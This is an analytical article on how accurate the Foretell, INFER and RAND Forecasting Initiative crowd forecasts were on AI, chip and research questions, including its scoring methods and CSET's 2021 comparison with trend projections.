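# How accurate were the Foretell, INFER and RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd forecasts on AI?

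## What the platform was and how its forecasts were scored

Crowd forecasting means asking many people for the probability of a future event and combining their answers into one figure. From 2020 until it closed, a public website called first Foretell, then INFER and finally the RAND Forecasting Initiative collected such forecasts for American policymakers. It covered technology, security and geopolitics, and AI was among its main subjects from the start. Accounts and scores carried over with each change of name, and the company Cultivate Labs ran the software throughout, so the three names refer to one platform with one record.

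### From Foretell to a read-only archive

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center, launched Foretell as a pilot project in June 2020. Experts were making sweeping predictions, such as a new cold war with China, that nobody could check for years. Foretell (2020) explained at the launch that the plan was to break each of these "scenarios" into "predictors", such as rising US-China tension, and each predictor into "metrics" that anyone could look up within three to 18 months, such as total US-China trade by the end of 2020. Every question on the site was to be a metric, which helps explain why many of the AI questions concern contracts, publications and funding, and few concern what AI systems would be able to do.

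The platform left Georgetown in January 2022. Adam Russell was then chief scientist of the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a government-funded center at the University of Maryland. Russell (2022) announced in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that ARLIS and Cultivate Labs would run it as INFER, short for "INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk", and that government policymakers would define the questions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, recommended a grant of $7,993,780 to ARLIS over two years for two forecasting platforms, so the public site cost less than that.

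RAND, a nonprofit research organization, took over the platform in February 2024 in partnership with Cultivate Labs and relaunched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September. By then it covered a wider range of subjects. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) lists work on Russian disinformation in Germany, African security, Syria and Chinese chipmaking tools, and reports 124 questions and 32,565 forecasts for the year. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on policy questions.

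RAND has since shut the platform down. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's closing notice gives no date or reason, but one forecaster's score history includes questions that ended on October 1, 2025. RAND's web page for the program was still up in March 2026, and by August 2026 the site was an archive. The archive lists seven seasons, the periods over which the platform ranked its forecasters, and a table of season dates shows five of them between 2020 and 2024. If the later seasons stayed annual, the seventh began in January 2026, and the platform probably closed within the following eight months.

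### Who the forecasters were

The archive's totals are 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts, 409 published questions and 298 scored ones. These totals cover all the platform's topics, including hurricanes and drug seizures, and only part of the activity was about AI.

The headcount also overstates the size of the crowd at any one time. The season leaderboards ranked 152 people in the first season, 450 in 2022 and 167 in 2024. The crowd was not a panel of AI specialists. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, described about 1,000 registered forecasters in October 2020, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. A month later Pineda (2020), in *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, interviewed some of the best performers and found they were not experts in the subjects they were forecasting. One was a programmer and another a master's student in computer science. The platform also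 paid a selected group of "Pro" forecasters from 2021, and RAND staff joined in September 2024.

### How a question worked

Each question had a background section explaining how the staff would judge the answer, often by naming a database. If the question asked for a quantity, the staff divided the possible answers into ranges, and each forecaster spread 100 percentage points across them. For a yes-or-no question, each forecaster gave a single probability. People could revise their forecasts until the closing date, but only their last forecast each day counted toward their score. Once the data came in, the staff resolved the question, meaning they declared which answer was right, and they had sole discretion over that decision.

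According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the crowd forecast would at first be the simple mean of everyone's forecasts, and the team intended to move later to methods that gave more weight to people with good track records. The FAQ gives no date or formula for that change, so the archived figures may come from more than one method. A simple mean can include outdated forecasts, because a forecast stays in the average until its owner changes it or quits the question. From April 2021 the site prompted people to confirm or update any forecast older than 30 days, as Cultivate Labs announced in *Introducing Foretell Season 02* (2021).

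Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) acknowledged that ranges also had drawbacks. If the staff chose them badly, most of the probability could fall in a single range and reveal little, and there was some evidence that ranges bias forecasters. In the new format for quantities, forecasters instead gave a middle estimate and an 80 percent interval for several future periods at once. The software fitted a curve to those points, divided the curve into ranges and scored the result as usual.

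### One question from start to finish

For example, a question from the platform's first summer asked how much the US Department of Defense would spend on AI research contracts between July 1 and December 31, 2020. The archived page, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), lists Bloomberg Government, a commercial data service, as the source. A contract counted if it was both filed by Bloomberg Government under artificial intelligence and machine learning and marked with a research and development code. The question opened on August 3 and closed on December 7, and the staff resolved it on April 26, 2021. It drew 109 forecasts from 83 people, so at least 57 of them forecast only once.

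The platform measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible answer, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if that answer turned out right or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the sum of the squares. Zero is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible result: complete certainty in a wrong answer. The archive shows the final crowd forecast, the last combined figure before closing, and the sum works out like this:

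| Spending on AI research contracts | Final crowd forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $200 million | 3% | No | 0.0009 |
| $200 million to $300 million | 7% | No | 0.0049 |
| $300 million to $400 million | 22% | No | 0.0484 |
| $400 million to $500 million | 35% | Yes | 0.4225 |
| More than $500 million | 33% | No | 0.1089 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.59** |

An uninformed forecast of 20 percent for each range would have scored 0.80. The crowd did better and gave the correct range its highest probability, but only two percentage points more than it gave the range above. Equal odds are also easy to beat, since the forecasters had a graph of past spending.

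The plain Brier score ignores the order of the ranges. It penalizes the 33 percent on "more than $500 million", the range next to the correct answer, as much as if it had been on "less than $200 million". *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, makes this point about ordered categories in general. One remedy is to score the forecast at each boundary between ranges (was spending above or below $200 million, above or below $300 million, and so on) and average the results. That method would give the crowd a score of about 0.11, against 0.30 for equal odds, a much wider margin. But the plain score of 0.59 is the safer figure, because the FAQ contains no separate rule for ordered ranges and the formula for Cultivate's platforms in Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*,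 is the plain sum.

This result also calls for caution because the question closed more than five months into the six-month period it asked about, so a diligent forecaster could have looked for early spending data. In a later analysis, Foretell conceded that several early questions had this problem. For those most at risk, the team recalculated the crowd forecast at an earlier date and found no material difference in the cases it checked. It also decided to close future questions before the forecast period began. The recalculation can't be repeated from the archive for the contracts question, because the archive has only the final figures for that question.

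### What the leaderboards measure

The archive also holds leaderboards, one for each season and one for all time. They rank people by relative Brier score, which Schuler and colleagues set out as follows. On each day that a forecaster has a live forecast, take that day's Brier score and subtract the median score of everyone forecasting that day. Add up the differences and divide by the number of days the question was open:

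relative Brier score = (1 / days open) × sum of (own daily score − median daily score)

A score below zero means the forecaster did better than the median. Days without a forecast add nothing to the score, so Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, described not forecasting as "effectively the median score". Foretell ranked people by the sum of these scores across questions.

Scoring forecasters relative to the median is a sensible way to compare people who answered different questions, because choosing hard ones doesn't hurt their scores. But it doesn't measure how accurate the crowd was. A forecaster gets the same leaderboard entry for a question, −0.1, whether she scored 0.1 against a median of 0.2, when most people were nearly right, or 1.1 against a median of 1.2, when nearly everyone was badly wrong.

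The relative score compares each forecaster with the median forecaster, and the combined forecast is often better than the median one. Say three people give an event probabilities of 90, 50 and 40 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.72. The median forecaster gets a relative score of zero, but the crowd forecast, the mean of 60 percent, does better, with a Brier score of 0.32. A forecaster can therefore "beat the crowd" on the leaderboard and still do worse than the crowd forecast. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, define the relative score against the aggregate instead, but the developer's account, the formula from Schuler and colleagues, and Pineda's (2021) explanation of negative scores in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* all use the median.

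A single question could also change a forecaster's total a lot. *Team achievements*, by the forecasting group Samotsvety, lists a member who finished fourth in the 2021 season with a score of −1.624. In 2025, another forecaster's score worsened by 1.646 on one question, which asked whether the United States would strike Iran before August.

The scoring rule could also have distorted the forecasts. Nuño Sempere, who ranked first on Foretell in November 2020, and Alex Lawsen proved that the rule was not "proper", meaning that a forecaster could sometimes expect a better score by reporting a false probability. This happens on questions that can end early. A forecast for the first two weeks counts for the whole score if the event happens and the question ends then, but for only two weeks out of 52 if the question runs all year. In their example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening within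 two weeks and otherwise never happens. A forecaster who knows this gets the best expected score by reporting 74 percent at the start.

They did not think forecasters were doing this deliberately, though they saw a pattern consistent with it on Good Judgment Open, another site running Cultivate's software. The damage to the AI record is probably limited. Questions about a quantity over a fixed period, like the one on defense contracts, cannot end early. On other questions, the incentive weakens as the deadline approaches, so it should affect the final crowd forecast least.

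### The questions without a score

The crowd's accuracy can therefore be judged only from its own forecasts on resolved questions. Of the 409 questions that the platform published, 298 received scores and 111, about 27 percent, did not. Administrators voided some of the 111, cancelling the question so that nobody's forecast counted. Others may still have been unresolved when the site closed, but the archive's totals do not separate the two groups.

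An accuracy figure from the archive covers only the 73 percent of questions that someone could eventually settle. There is little reason to assume that the missing questions are a random sample, so their absence may also bias the figure, not just shrink the record. Questions with distant deadlines, or with data sources that changed or disappeared, are more likely to go unscored, and in AI policy those may well be the most important ones.

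## The 2021 test against trend projections

In early 2021, CSET compared Foretell's crowd forecasts with projections that simply extended past values. If the projections had done as well, the crowd would have added little. The comparison covered the 16 questions about measurable trends that had resolved by then. The crowd was more accurate across the 16 as a whole and across the nine about AI.

### From scenarios to metrics

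The method comes from *Future Indices*, the October 2020 brief by Page and colleagues. Crowds forecast best on narrow questions with near deadlines, but policymakers want to know about broad developments years away. To address this, the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed using clusters of short-term questions that together bear on a large one. Page and colleagues tried a simplified version, applying Foretell's scenarios, predictors and metrics to three possible futures for 2025. The metrics for rising US-China tension, for instance, were trade, visas for Chinese nationals with extraordinary abilities, Americans' unfavorable views of China, and Japanese fighter sorties against Chinese aircraft.

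Each metric then had two forecasts, one from the crowd and one from exponential smoothing, a formula that averages past values and gives older values less weight. The version CSET used also estimates a trend and a seasonal pattern and carries both forward. It puts a 95 percent confidence interval around its projection, a range that should contain the actual value 19 times in 20 if the future behaves like the past.

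When the crowd's forecast is far from the projection, people expect something that the historical data alone would not suggest. To compare such gaps across dollars, percentages and numbers of papers, Page and colleagues divided each by the width of the interval:

trend departure = (value − projected value) / width of the 95 percent confidence interval

A metric with a steady history has a narrow interval, so even a modest deviation counts as a large departure. Averaging the departures of several metrics then gives one figure for a predictor. The crowd's forecasts for the four tension metrics gave departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0 in the direction of more tension, an average of 0.6. Page and colleagues noted that giving trade half the weight and the Japanese sorties a tenth would raise this to 0.8. They did not compute a figure for each scenario, because with so few metrics, averaging again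 would have magnified the errors.

### US-China trade in 2020

CSET illustrated the test with US-China trade in goods in 2020. The formula projected $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion:

- Forecast departure: (510 − 635) / 151 = −0.8
- Actual departure: (560 − 635) / 151 = −0.5
- Crowd error: the difference between the two, 0.3
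- Projection error: the size of the actual departure, 0.5

The crowd correctly predicted that trade would fall short of the trend, but it expected too large a shortfall. The projected value cancels out of the crowd's error, which is the difference between its $510 billion forecast and the actual $560 billion, divided by the interval. The test therefore measures how far each forecast was from the actual value, on a common scale. It uses only the crowd's mean and ignores how people spread their probabilities.

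The trend projection was a weak benchmark in this case. Trade had also been about $560 billion in 2019, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right and beaten both the crowd and the projection. CSET compared the crowd only with the projection, so its results don't show how the crowd would have done against a no-change forecast on the other metrics.

### What CSET found

Across the 16 metrics, the crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. CSET also counted wins, treating any difference in error below 0.1 as a tie. The crowd won on nine metrics, the projection won on two, and five were ties. These are the rows on AI:

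| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast departure | Projection error | Crowd error | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI news mentioning privacy and security | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Crowd |
| Ratio of AI publications to job postings | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Crowd |
| Negative news on facial recognition | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tie |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie |
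| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | Crowd |
| Defense AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Crowd |
| Defense AI grants | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tie |
| Jobs requiring machine learning skills | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | Crowd |
| Computer vision's share of AI papers | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | Projection |
| **Average error** | | | **0.46** | **0.26** | |

The averages are approximate because they come from CSET's rounded figures. They also include a correction to CSET's table, which gives the projection error for the ratio of publications to job postings as 0.5 instead of 0.9, the size of the actual departure. Only 0.9 reproduces CSET's overall mean of 0.54. The minus signs in that row also look wrong, because according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the ratio of AI publications to machine learning research job* (2020), the 2020 ratio was between 0.9 and 1.2, well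 above the comparable figures of 0.57 for 2019 and 0.44 for 2018. Reversing both signs would not change the errors.

CSET wanted a tool that would warn policymakers of surprises, and the crowd did well at this. CSET counted anything below 0.3 as no departure from trend, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. The crowd forecast departures of at least 0.3 on eight of the 16 metrics, and all eight departed by at least that much in the predicted direction. It missed four other departures, in defense AI grants, funding for private tech companies, and both facial recognition metrics.

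The facial recognition forecasts missed for the same reason. The crowd expected the technology to stay as prominent and controversial as its history suggested, but both metrics fell. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. news articles about facial recognition will have a* (2020) asked what share of those articles a sentiment-analysis model would judge negative between July and September 2020. The crowd's final forecast gave a 57 percent chance that the share would exceed half, but it was between 40 and 50 percent. The forecast for company funding was much worse. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much new funding will facial recognition companies raise* (2020), the crowd gave a 30 percent chance to more than $1.1 billion and only 6 percent to the correct answer, less than $200 million. Its Brier score was 1.11, while equal odds on every answer would have scored 0.80. CSET's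 test still counts this question as a tie because the formula's error was about as large.

CSET's website has another version of the analysis, *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, with a weaker result. It gives mean errors of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projection (0.55 further down the page), with eight wins for the crowd, three for the projection and five ties. It lists defense AI contracts among the crowd's biggest misses, with spending below the projection, whereas the forecasting platform's copy shows spending above the projection and a win for the crowd.

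The most likely explanation is that CSET first used incomplete contract data and later corrected one copy. The March issue of *Forecasting Newsletter* (Sempere, 2021) mentioned the analysis, but the staff did not resolve the contracts question until April 26. The numbers fit this explanation, since changing the actual departure for contracts from about −0.65 to 0.4 would alone account for the change in both averages and in the count of wins. The platform's version is probably better, but revising a single figure visibly changed the result.

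### How strong the evidence is

CSET called the crowd's lead significant but reported no statistical test. One simple check is a sign test, which counts wins and ignores ties. If the crowd and the formula were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as nine to two would occur about 7 percent of the time. The figure is 23 percent for the earlier count of eight to three and 22 percent for the AI metrics alone, which split five to one. None of these is below the usual 5 percent threshold.

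A paired t-test, which accounts for the size of each difference, is more favorable to the crowd, with a p-value of about 3 percent for all 16 metrics. But the test assumes the metrics are independent, and they overlap. Two concern facial recognition, two concern defense spending on AI, and two count papers on the same preprint server. Most also cover the same few months of 2020.

Those months were unusually hard for a formula that extrapolates from past data. Half of the crowd's total advantage comes from two metrics: the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work, and the share of O-1 visas, for people of extraordinary ability, that went to Chinese nationals. The pandemic disrupted office work and travel. Without these two metrics, the mean errors are about 0.24 for the crowd and 0.40 for the projection, so the crowd still leads, but by less. The actual values also fell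 outside the formula's 95 percent intervals on at least five of the 16 metrics, when fewer than one miss would be expected.

It was fair for the crowd to use its knowledge of the pandemic, since the main reason to ask people for forecasts is that they can notice things a formula can't. But the test covers only one disrupted year, so it can't show whether the crowd would keep its lead in calmer times. On the four metrics that stayed close to their trends, the crowd and the formula had the same average error, about 0.08.

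A more serious problem, already seen with the defense contracts question, is that forecasters could see part of the period they were forecasting. Dates in the archive show that this was true of at least 14 of the 16 questions, including all nine on AI. The questions on AI papers and machine learning jobs closed on October 1, the day after their quarter ended. Those on computer vision papers, defense AI grants, defense contracts and facial recognition funding closed on December 7, with just over three weeks of a six-month period left. The text of the ratio question also gave the 2020 figure as of October 15, which was 0.85. The formula used only data from earlier years.

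Question 34 in the archive, on AI privacy news, asked what percentage of US news articles about AI would mention both privacy and security between June 15 and August 15, 2020. It was open for that whole period, so forecasters could see nearly all the relevant news before it closed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. news articles about AI will be about privacy* (2020) gives the closing date as August 16, and a forecaster's score history on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site gives the time as 03:59 UTC, which was 11:59 p.m. on August 15 in Washington.

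If forecasters did look at the news, it didn't help them much. The crowd put 49 percent on a share between 0.5 and 1.0 percent and only 23 percent on the correct range, between 1.0 and 1.5 percent. Its Brier score was 0.87, worse than the 0.75 it would have earned by giving the four ranges equal odds. Yet this was the crowd's biggest win over the trend projections among the AI metrics, because CSET's test uses the mean forecast. If we use the midpoint of each range, and 1.75 percent for the open-ended top one, the crowd's mean was about 0.95 percent, just below the correct range. The formula's projection was much further off. A forecast can therefore beat the trend comfortably on this test while giving the highest probability to the wrong range.

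CSET's recalculations from earlier dates found no material difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis does not list the questions CSET checked. The archive also suggests that late information had a limited effect. On Question 34, 57 people made 63 forecasts, so almost nobody updated. When the question on facial recognition funding closed, five months of deals had already taken place, yet the crowd still considered the correct answer very unlikely.

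Late information probably did not create the crowd's overall lead, though it may well have helped on particular questions, most obviously the ratio of publications to job postings. This matters for the AI result because that question and the privacy news question together account for about 70 percent of the crowd's advantage on the nine AI metrics. On the other seven, the average errors are about 0.24 for the crowd and 0.31 for the formula. There is therefore some evidence that the crowd beat the trend on AI, but it is limited.

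### The three scenarios for 2025

CSET had built the metrics to show which of three futures was approaching. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, described them when the site launched:

- **Domestic & Securitized:** US-China tension rises while the economy stays weak. Private money for speculative AI work dries up and defense funding grows.
- **Virtually Integrated:** Tension eases, the AI industry booms and tech companies hire remote workers around the world.
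- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** Tension rises and the AI industry booms. Tech companies resist security restrictions and clash with the Pentagon.

They left out a world with less tension and a weaker AI industry, which CSET considered unlikely. By October 2020, the crowd's forecasts gave the following picture:

| Predictor | Crowd's forecast departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
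|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tension | 0.6 | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Defense investment in AI research | 0.2 | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Skilled-labor migration | −0.3 | Fits | Does not fit | Not a predictor |
| Remote tech work | 5.2 | Does not fit | Fits | Not a predictor |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely and were close in likelihood, with the commercial investment figure slightly favoring Tense Economic-Security Balance. The crowd never gave probabilities for the scenarios themselves, so there is no scenario forecast to score. The AI signals were also weak, since both investment figures were 0.2, below the level that CSET later counted as a departure from trend.

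Of the three, Tense Economic-Security Balance came closest to what happened. In *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), RAND warned that growing tension between the two countries risked economic warfare and even military conflict. Only 21 percent of Americans had a favorable view of China in the Pew Research Center's 2025 poll, according to Metaculus' *What percent of Americans will hold a favorable view of China* (2025). Private investment in AI also continued. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) put global venture investment at a record $332.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, including $122 billion for OpenAI.

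The scenario was less accurate about relations with the Pentagon. It had the AI industry resisting the Pentagon in 2025, but in July of that year NBC reported that the Defense Department had granted Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million for AI work. The October 2020 data could not have shown whether the industry would resist, because CSET did not ask the crowd about that relationship until its 2021 issue campaign.

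The shift to remote work, a feature of the Virtually Integrated world, also came true. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nearly 600 million job postings in five countries and described the pandemic's shift to remote work as enduring. This was by far the largest departure in the crowd's 2020 forecasts, but it had no bearing on the scenario that fit best.

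Some of the metrics were also poor proxies for what they were meant to measure. Falling trade was supposed to indicate rising US-China tension, but RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2021) records that trade recovered to more than $650 billion in 2022. The crowd had given that range a 30 percent chance. The rivalry continued despite the recovery, so an accurate trade forecast would have pointed to the wrong scenario.

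## How individual AI questions turned out

CSET's test reduced each crowd forecast to a single number. The archive's question pages give the crowd's full final forecast and the answer, so they also show how much probability the crowd gave to the actual outcome. The table lists 14 questions in the order they opened. Six concern AI research and funding, and eight concern chips, which AI systems need in large numbers. The Brier scores are calculated from the rounded percentages on each page, and the last column gives the score for assigning equal probability to every answer.

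| Question | Open | Forecasters | Outcome | Final crowd forecast for that outcome | Brier score | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI papers with a Chinese co-author, 2021 | Oct 22, 2020 to Apr 1, 2021 | 106 | 15% to 17% | 21% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | Nov 11, 2020 to Mar 1, 2021 | 62 | More than $5.7 billion | 11% | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2021 | Nov 18, 2020 to Mar 1, 2021 | 59 | More than $380 billion | 8% | 1.16 | 0.80 |
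| Top Chinese chipmakers facing new US export controls, 2021 | Dec 15, 2020 to Apr 1, 2021 | 88 | None | 64% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| NVIDIA acquires Arm by March 31, 2022 | Dec 23, 2020 to Aug 17, 2021 | 141 | No | 79% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| AI papers on arXiv, second half of 2021 | Jan 6 to Jul 1, 2021 | 66 | Fewer than 26,000 | 1% | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | Apr 20, 2021 to Jan 1, 2023 | 72 | $8.5 billion to $10 billion | 71% | 0.12 | 0.80 |
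| Chinese chip imports, 2022 | Apr 20, 2021 to Jan 1, 2023 | 70 | More than $410 billion | 36% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, 2022 | Apr 20, 2021 to Jan 1, 2023 | 63 | $35 billion to $45 billion | 53% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| US exports of chipmaking equipment to China, 2022 | Apr 20, 2021 to Jan 1, 2023 | 82 | $5 billion to $6 billion | 30% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Money raised by AI companies founded in the last year, as of June 30, 2022 | Feb 17 to Jun 30, 2022 | 78 | More than $300 million | 97% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
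| Second place in citations of high-impact AI papers, 2022 | May 26, 2022 to Jan 1, 2023 | 45 | EU | 59% | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Second place in high-impact AI articles, 2022 | Sep 7, 2022 to Jan 1, 2023 | 31 | EU | 76% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Chinese institution first in high-impact AI papers, 2022 | Sep 7, 2022 to Jan 1, 2023 | 33 | Yes | 73% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The crowd's average score was 0.49, against 0.74 for equal odds, and it beat equal odds on ten of the 14 questions.

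The six questions in the table are not a random sample of the platform's AI questions, and the platform scored many more. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard for the topic *Artificial Intelligence*, one forecaster had scores on 21 questions by September 2024. The table includes no questions that opened after September 2022, so it omits the 2023 "Mission: AI Advancement" challenge, which a RAND Forecasting Initiative score page lists among the topics. It also omits the 2020 questions on defense contracts, AI privacy news and facial recognition funding. Including those would raise the average to 0.56.

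### Forecasting early and forecasting late

The average combines two groups of questions with very different results. On eight questions, forecasters could keep updating until the end of the period the question covered. The crowd beat equal odds on all eight, with an average score of 0.29. The other six questions closed months before the answer was due, and the crowd averaged 0.77 on them, slightly worse than the 0.73 for equal odds.

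The staff asked twice about U.S. chip exports to China. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports of semiconductor* (2020) covered the first half of 2021 and closed on March 1. The crowd's mean forecast was $5 billion, and exports exceeded $5.7 billion. The question about 2022 stayed open for forecasts until the year ended, and the crowd gave 71 percent to the correct range, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive. To get this right, the crowd had to notice that exports were falling from their pace in the first half of 2021, which was more than $11.4 billion a year.

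Forecasts of Chinese chip imports followed a similar pattern. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), the crowd gave the correct range for 2021 a probability of 8 percent. Its mean forecast of $325 billion was at least $55 billion too low. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd gave the correct range for 2022 a probability of 36 percent but still thought the range below it was slightly more likely.

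Forecasters in the first round had less data because they made their forecasts before the figures for Chinese imports in 2020 and US exports in the second half of 2020 came out. They also rarely updated. On US exports, 62 people made 79 forecasts in the first round, while 72 people made 606 in the second, which stayed open much longer.

The number of AI papers posted on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before publication, gives a third comparison. For the third quarter of 2020, the crowd's mean forecast of 10,793 was close to the actual count of 10,808, but forecasting had stayed open until the day after the quarter ended. The question about the second half of 2021 closed just as that period began, and the crowd gave a probability of only 1 percent to the correct answer, fewer than 26,000, which resulted in the worst score in the table.

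The choice of ranges may have contributed to that miss. Four of the five ranges on the RAND Forecasting Initiative page were above 26,000, which could easily have led forecasters to think a higher number was normal. Doubling the figure for the third quarter of 2020 gives about 21,600 papers per half-year, so the lowest range, "fewer than 26,000", allowed for growth of up to 20 percent from that pace. The crowd put a 63 percent probability on more than 30,000, which needed growth of at least 39 percent.

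The crowd did worse than equal odds on four questions, all of which were about quantities and closed early. It still did worse on all four under a more forgiving rule that scores forecasts at each boundary between ranges.

However, some of the difference between the two rounds may be because 2021 was an unusual year for chips and harder to forecast. The USITC, a US federal agency that studies trade, found that the pandemic drove strong demand for electronics. It attributed the rise in US exports to China partly to stockpiling by the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. Forecasters can also be wrong even when they have recent data, as the facial recognition funding question showed.

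Stockpiling also makes the answers harder to interpret. CSET designed the chip questions to track China's access to foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, and it treated chip imports as a sign of access. But companies that expect to lose access have a reason to buy more while they can, so a correct forecast of rising imports could have misled a policymaker about China's access.

The crowd's forecasts on chipmaking equipment fall between the clear successes and the misses. For Chinese imports in 2022, the crowd put 53 percent on the correct range, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive. For US exports to China, it put 51 percent on $6 billion to $7 billion and 30 percent on the range below. The initiative's staff recorded $5.87 billion, only about $134 million below the crowd's preferred range.

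### Research rankings and AI funding

Three of the crowd's successes were on questions about who leads in AI research, which were probably among the easiest questions. They used OECD figures based on the publication database Scopus. A paper counted as "high impact" if it had more than 1.5 times the average citations for comparable papers.

The crowd favored the correct outcome on three RAND Forecasting Initiative questions from 2022. It gave the EU 76 percent on *Which country will have published the second most "high impact" journal articles* and 59 percent on *Which country or union will have the second most citations*. It gave "yes" 73 percent on *In 2022, will a Chinese institution have the most "high impact" AI*.

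Rankings like these change slowly, because a country's output depends on how many researchers it has and on work they began years earlier. Forecasters had until the last day of 2022 to look up past rankings in the same data that would decide the answer. The crowd gave China only a 2 percent chance of second place, presumably because it expected China to come first, so both EU questions were a choice between the EU and the United States. Splitting the probability evenly between those two would have scored 0.50. The crowd did better, scoring 0.10 and 0.27, but if the EU had already been second the year before, copying the old ranking would have scored a perfect 0. All three answers also came from one source and one year, so they are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be.

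The near-perfect score on AI investment is even weaker evidence of foresight. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *On 30 June 2022, how much funding will Crunchbase's* (2022) concerned the total funding shown on a public web page run by Crunchbase, a company that tracks startups. In January 2022, the page listed 257 AI companies founded in the past year, with $224.1 million in total funding. Forecasters could check the page until the day staff took the answer from it. By then the crowd gave a 97 percent probability to a total above $300 million.

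The crowd did worse on research ties between the United States and China. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) closed three months into 2021. At closing, the crowd gave a 44 percent probability to a share between 17 and 19 percent and a 31 percent probability to higher shares. The answer was between 15 and 17 percent. According to the question's background section, the decoupling visible in trade and immigration did not yet appear to be affecting research. This may have encouraged forecasters to expect little change.

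### Export controls, Arm and DeepSeek

Early forecasts did better on questions about whether something would happen at all. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) covered five companies and left out two that the United States had recently restricted. With nine months left in 2021, the crowd gave a 64 percent chance that none of the five would face new controls, and none did.

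RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will NVIDIA acquire Arm by March 31, 2022* (2020) was about the American chip company's agreed purchase of Arm, a British firm whose designs were in 95 percent of the world's smartphones. The deal still needed approval from several governments. The crowd began near even odds and had fallen to 21 percent when forecasting closed in August 2021, more than seven months before the deadline. This is probably the most impressive forecast in the table, since nobody could look up the answer and the crowd moved a long way in the right direction. Still, the correct answer to both questions was no change, so these two cases can't show whether the crowd judged the events well or just tended to expect the status quo.

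A later question had the opposite result. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024) opened in October 2024 and was about whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of AI answers. In late November, the crowd put the chance at 24 percent and one forecaster put it at 4 percent, according to that forecaster's *Forecasted Questions* page from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third on January 23, 2025, and the initiative's staff resolved the question as yes.

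The 24 percent can't be scored as a final forecast because the crowd may have raised its forecast in the final two months, and one event doesn't prove that 24 percent was unreasonable. But this is the only question here about how good AI models would become, and the crowd thought the outcome unlikely two months beforehand.

### The miss on defense AI grants

The crowd also overestimated how much the US Department of Defense would spend on AI grants in 2020. Its mean forecast was $94.6 million, more than twice the recorded $41.3 million.

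The original RAND Forecasting Initiative question lists its period as July 1 to December 31, 2020, but its 2021 successor describes that period as July 1 to September 30. The six-month period is almost certainly correct, because forecasting stayed open until December 7 and the staff planned to wait for data through the end of the year. Someone probably copied the sentence about July to September from the successor to the arXiv question, where it is correct.

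The recorded value, which came from Dimensions, a commercial database of grants and publications, may have been too low. CSET was already using it in an analysis published by March 2021. Administrators later voided the successor question because "back-filled data has undermined the integrity of the question," according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative page. Grants from earlier periods were still being added to the database, which changed the totals.

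This kind of delay makes a crowd look too optimistic, because forecasters see past figures that have had years to fill in, while the staff judge them against a recent figure that is still incomplete. In this case there was a warning sign in the question's background section, which reported only $7.1 million in grants for 2020 through May 27. Forecasters could have taken that as either a sharp drop in spending or a sign that the database was far behind.

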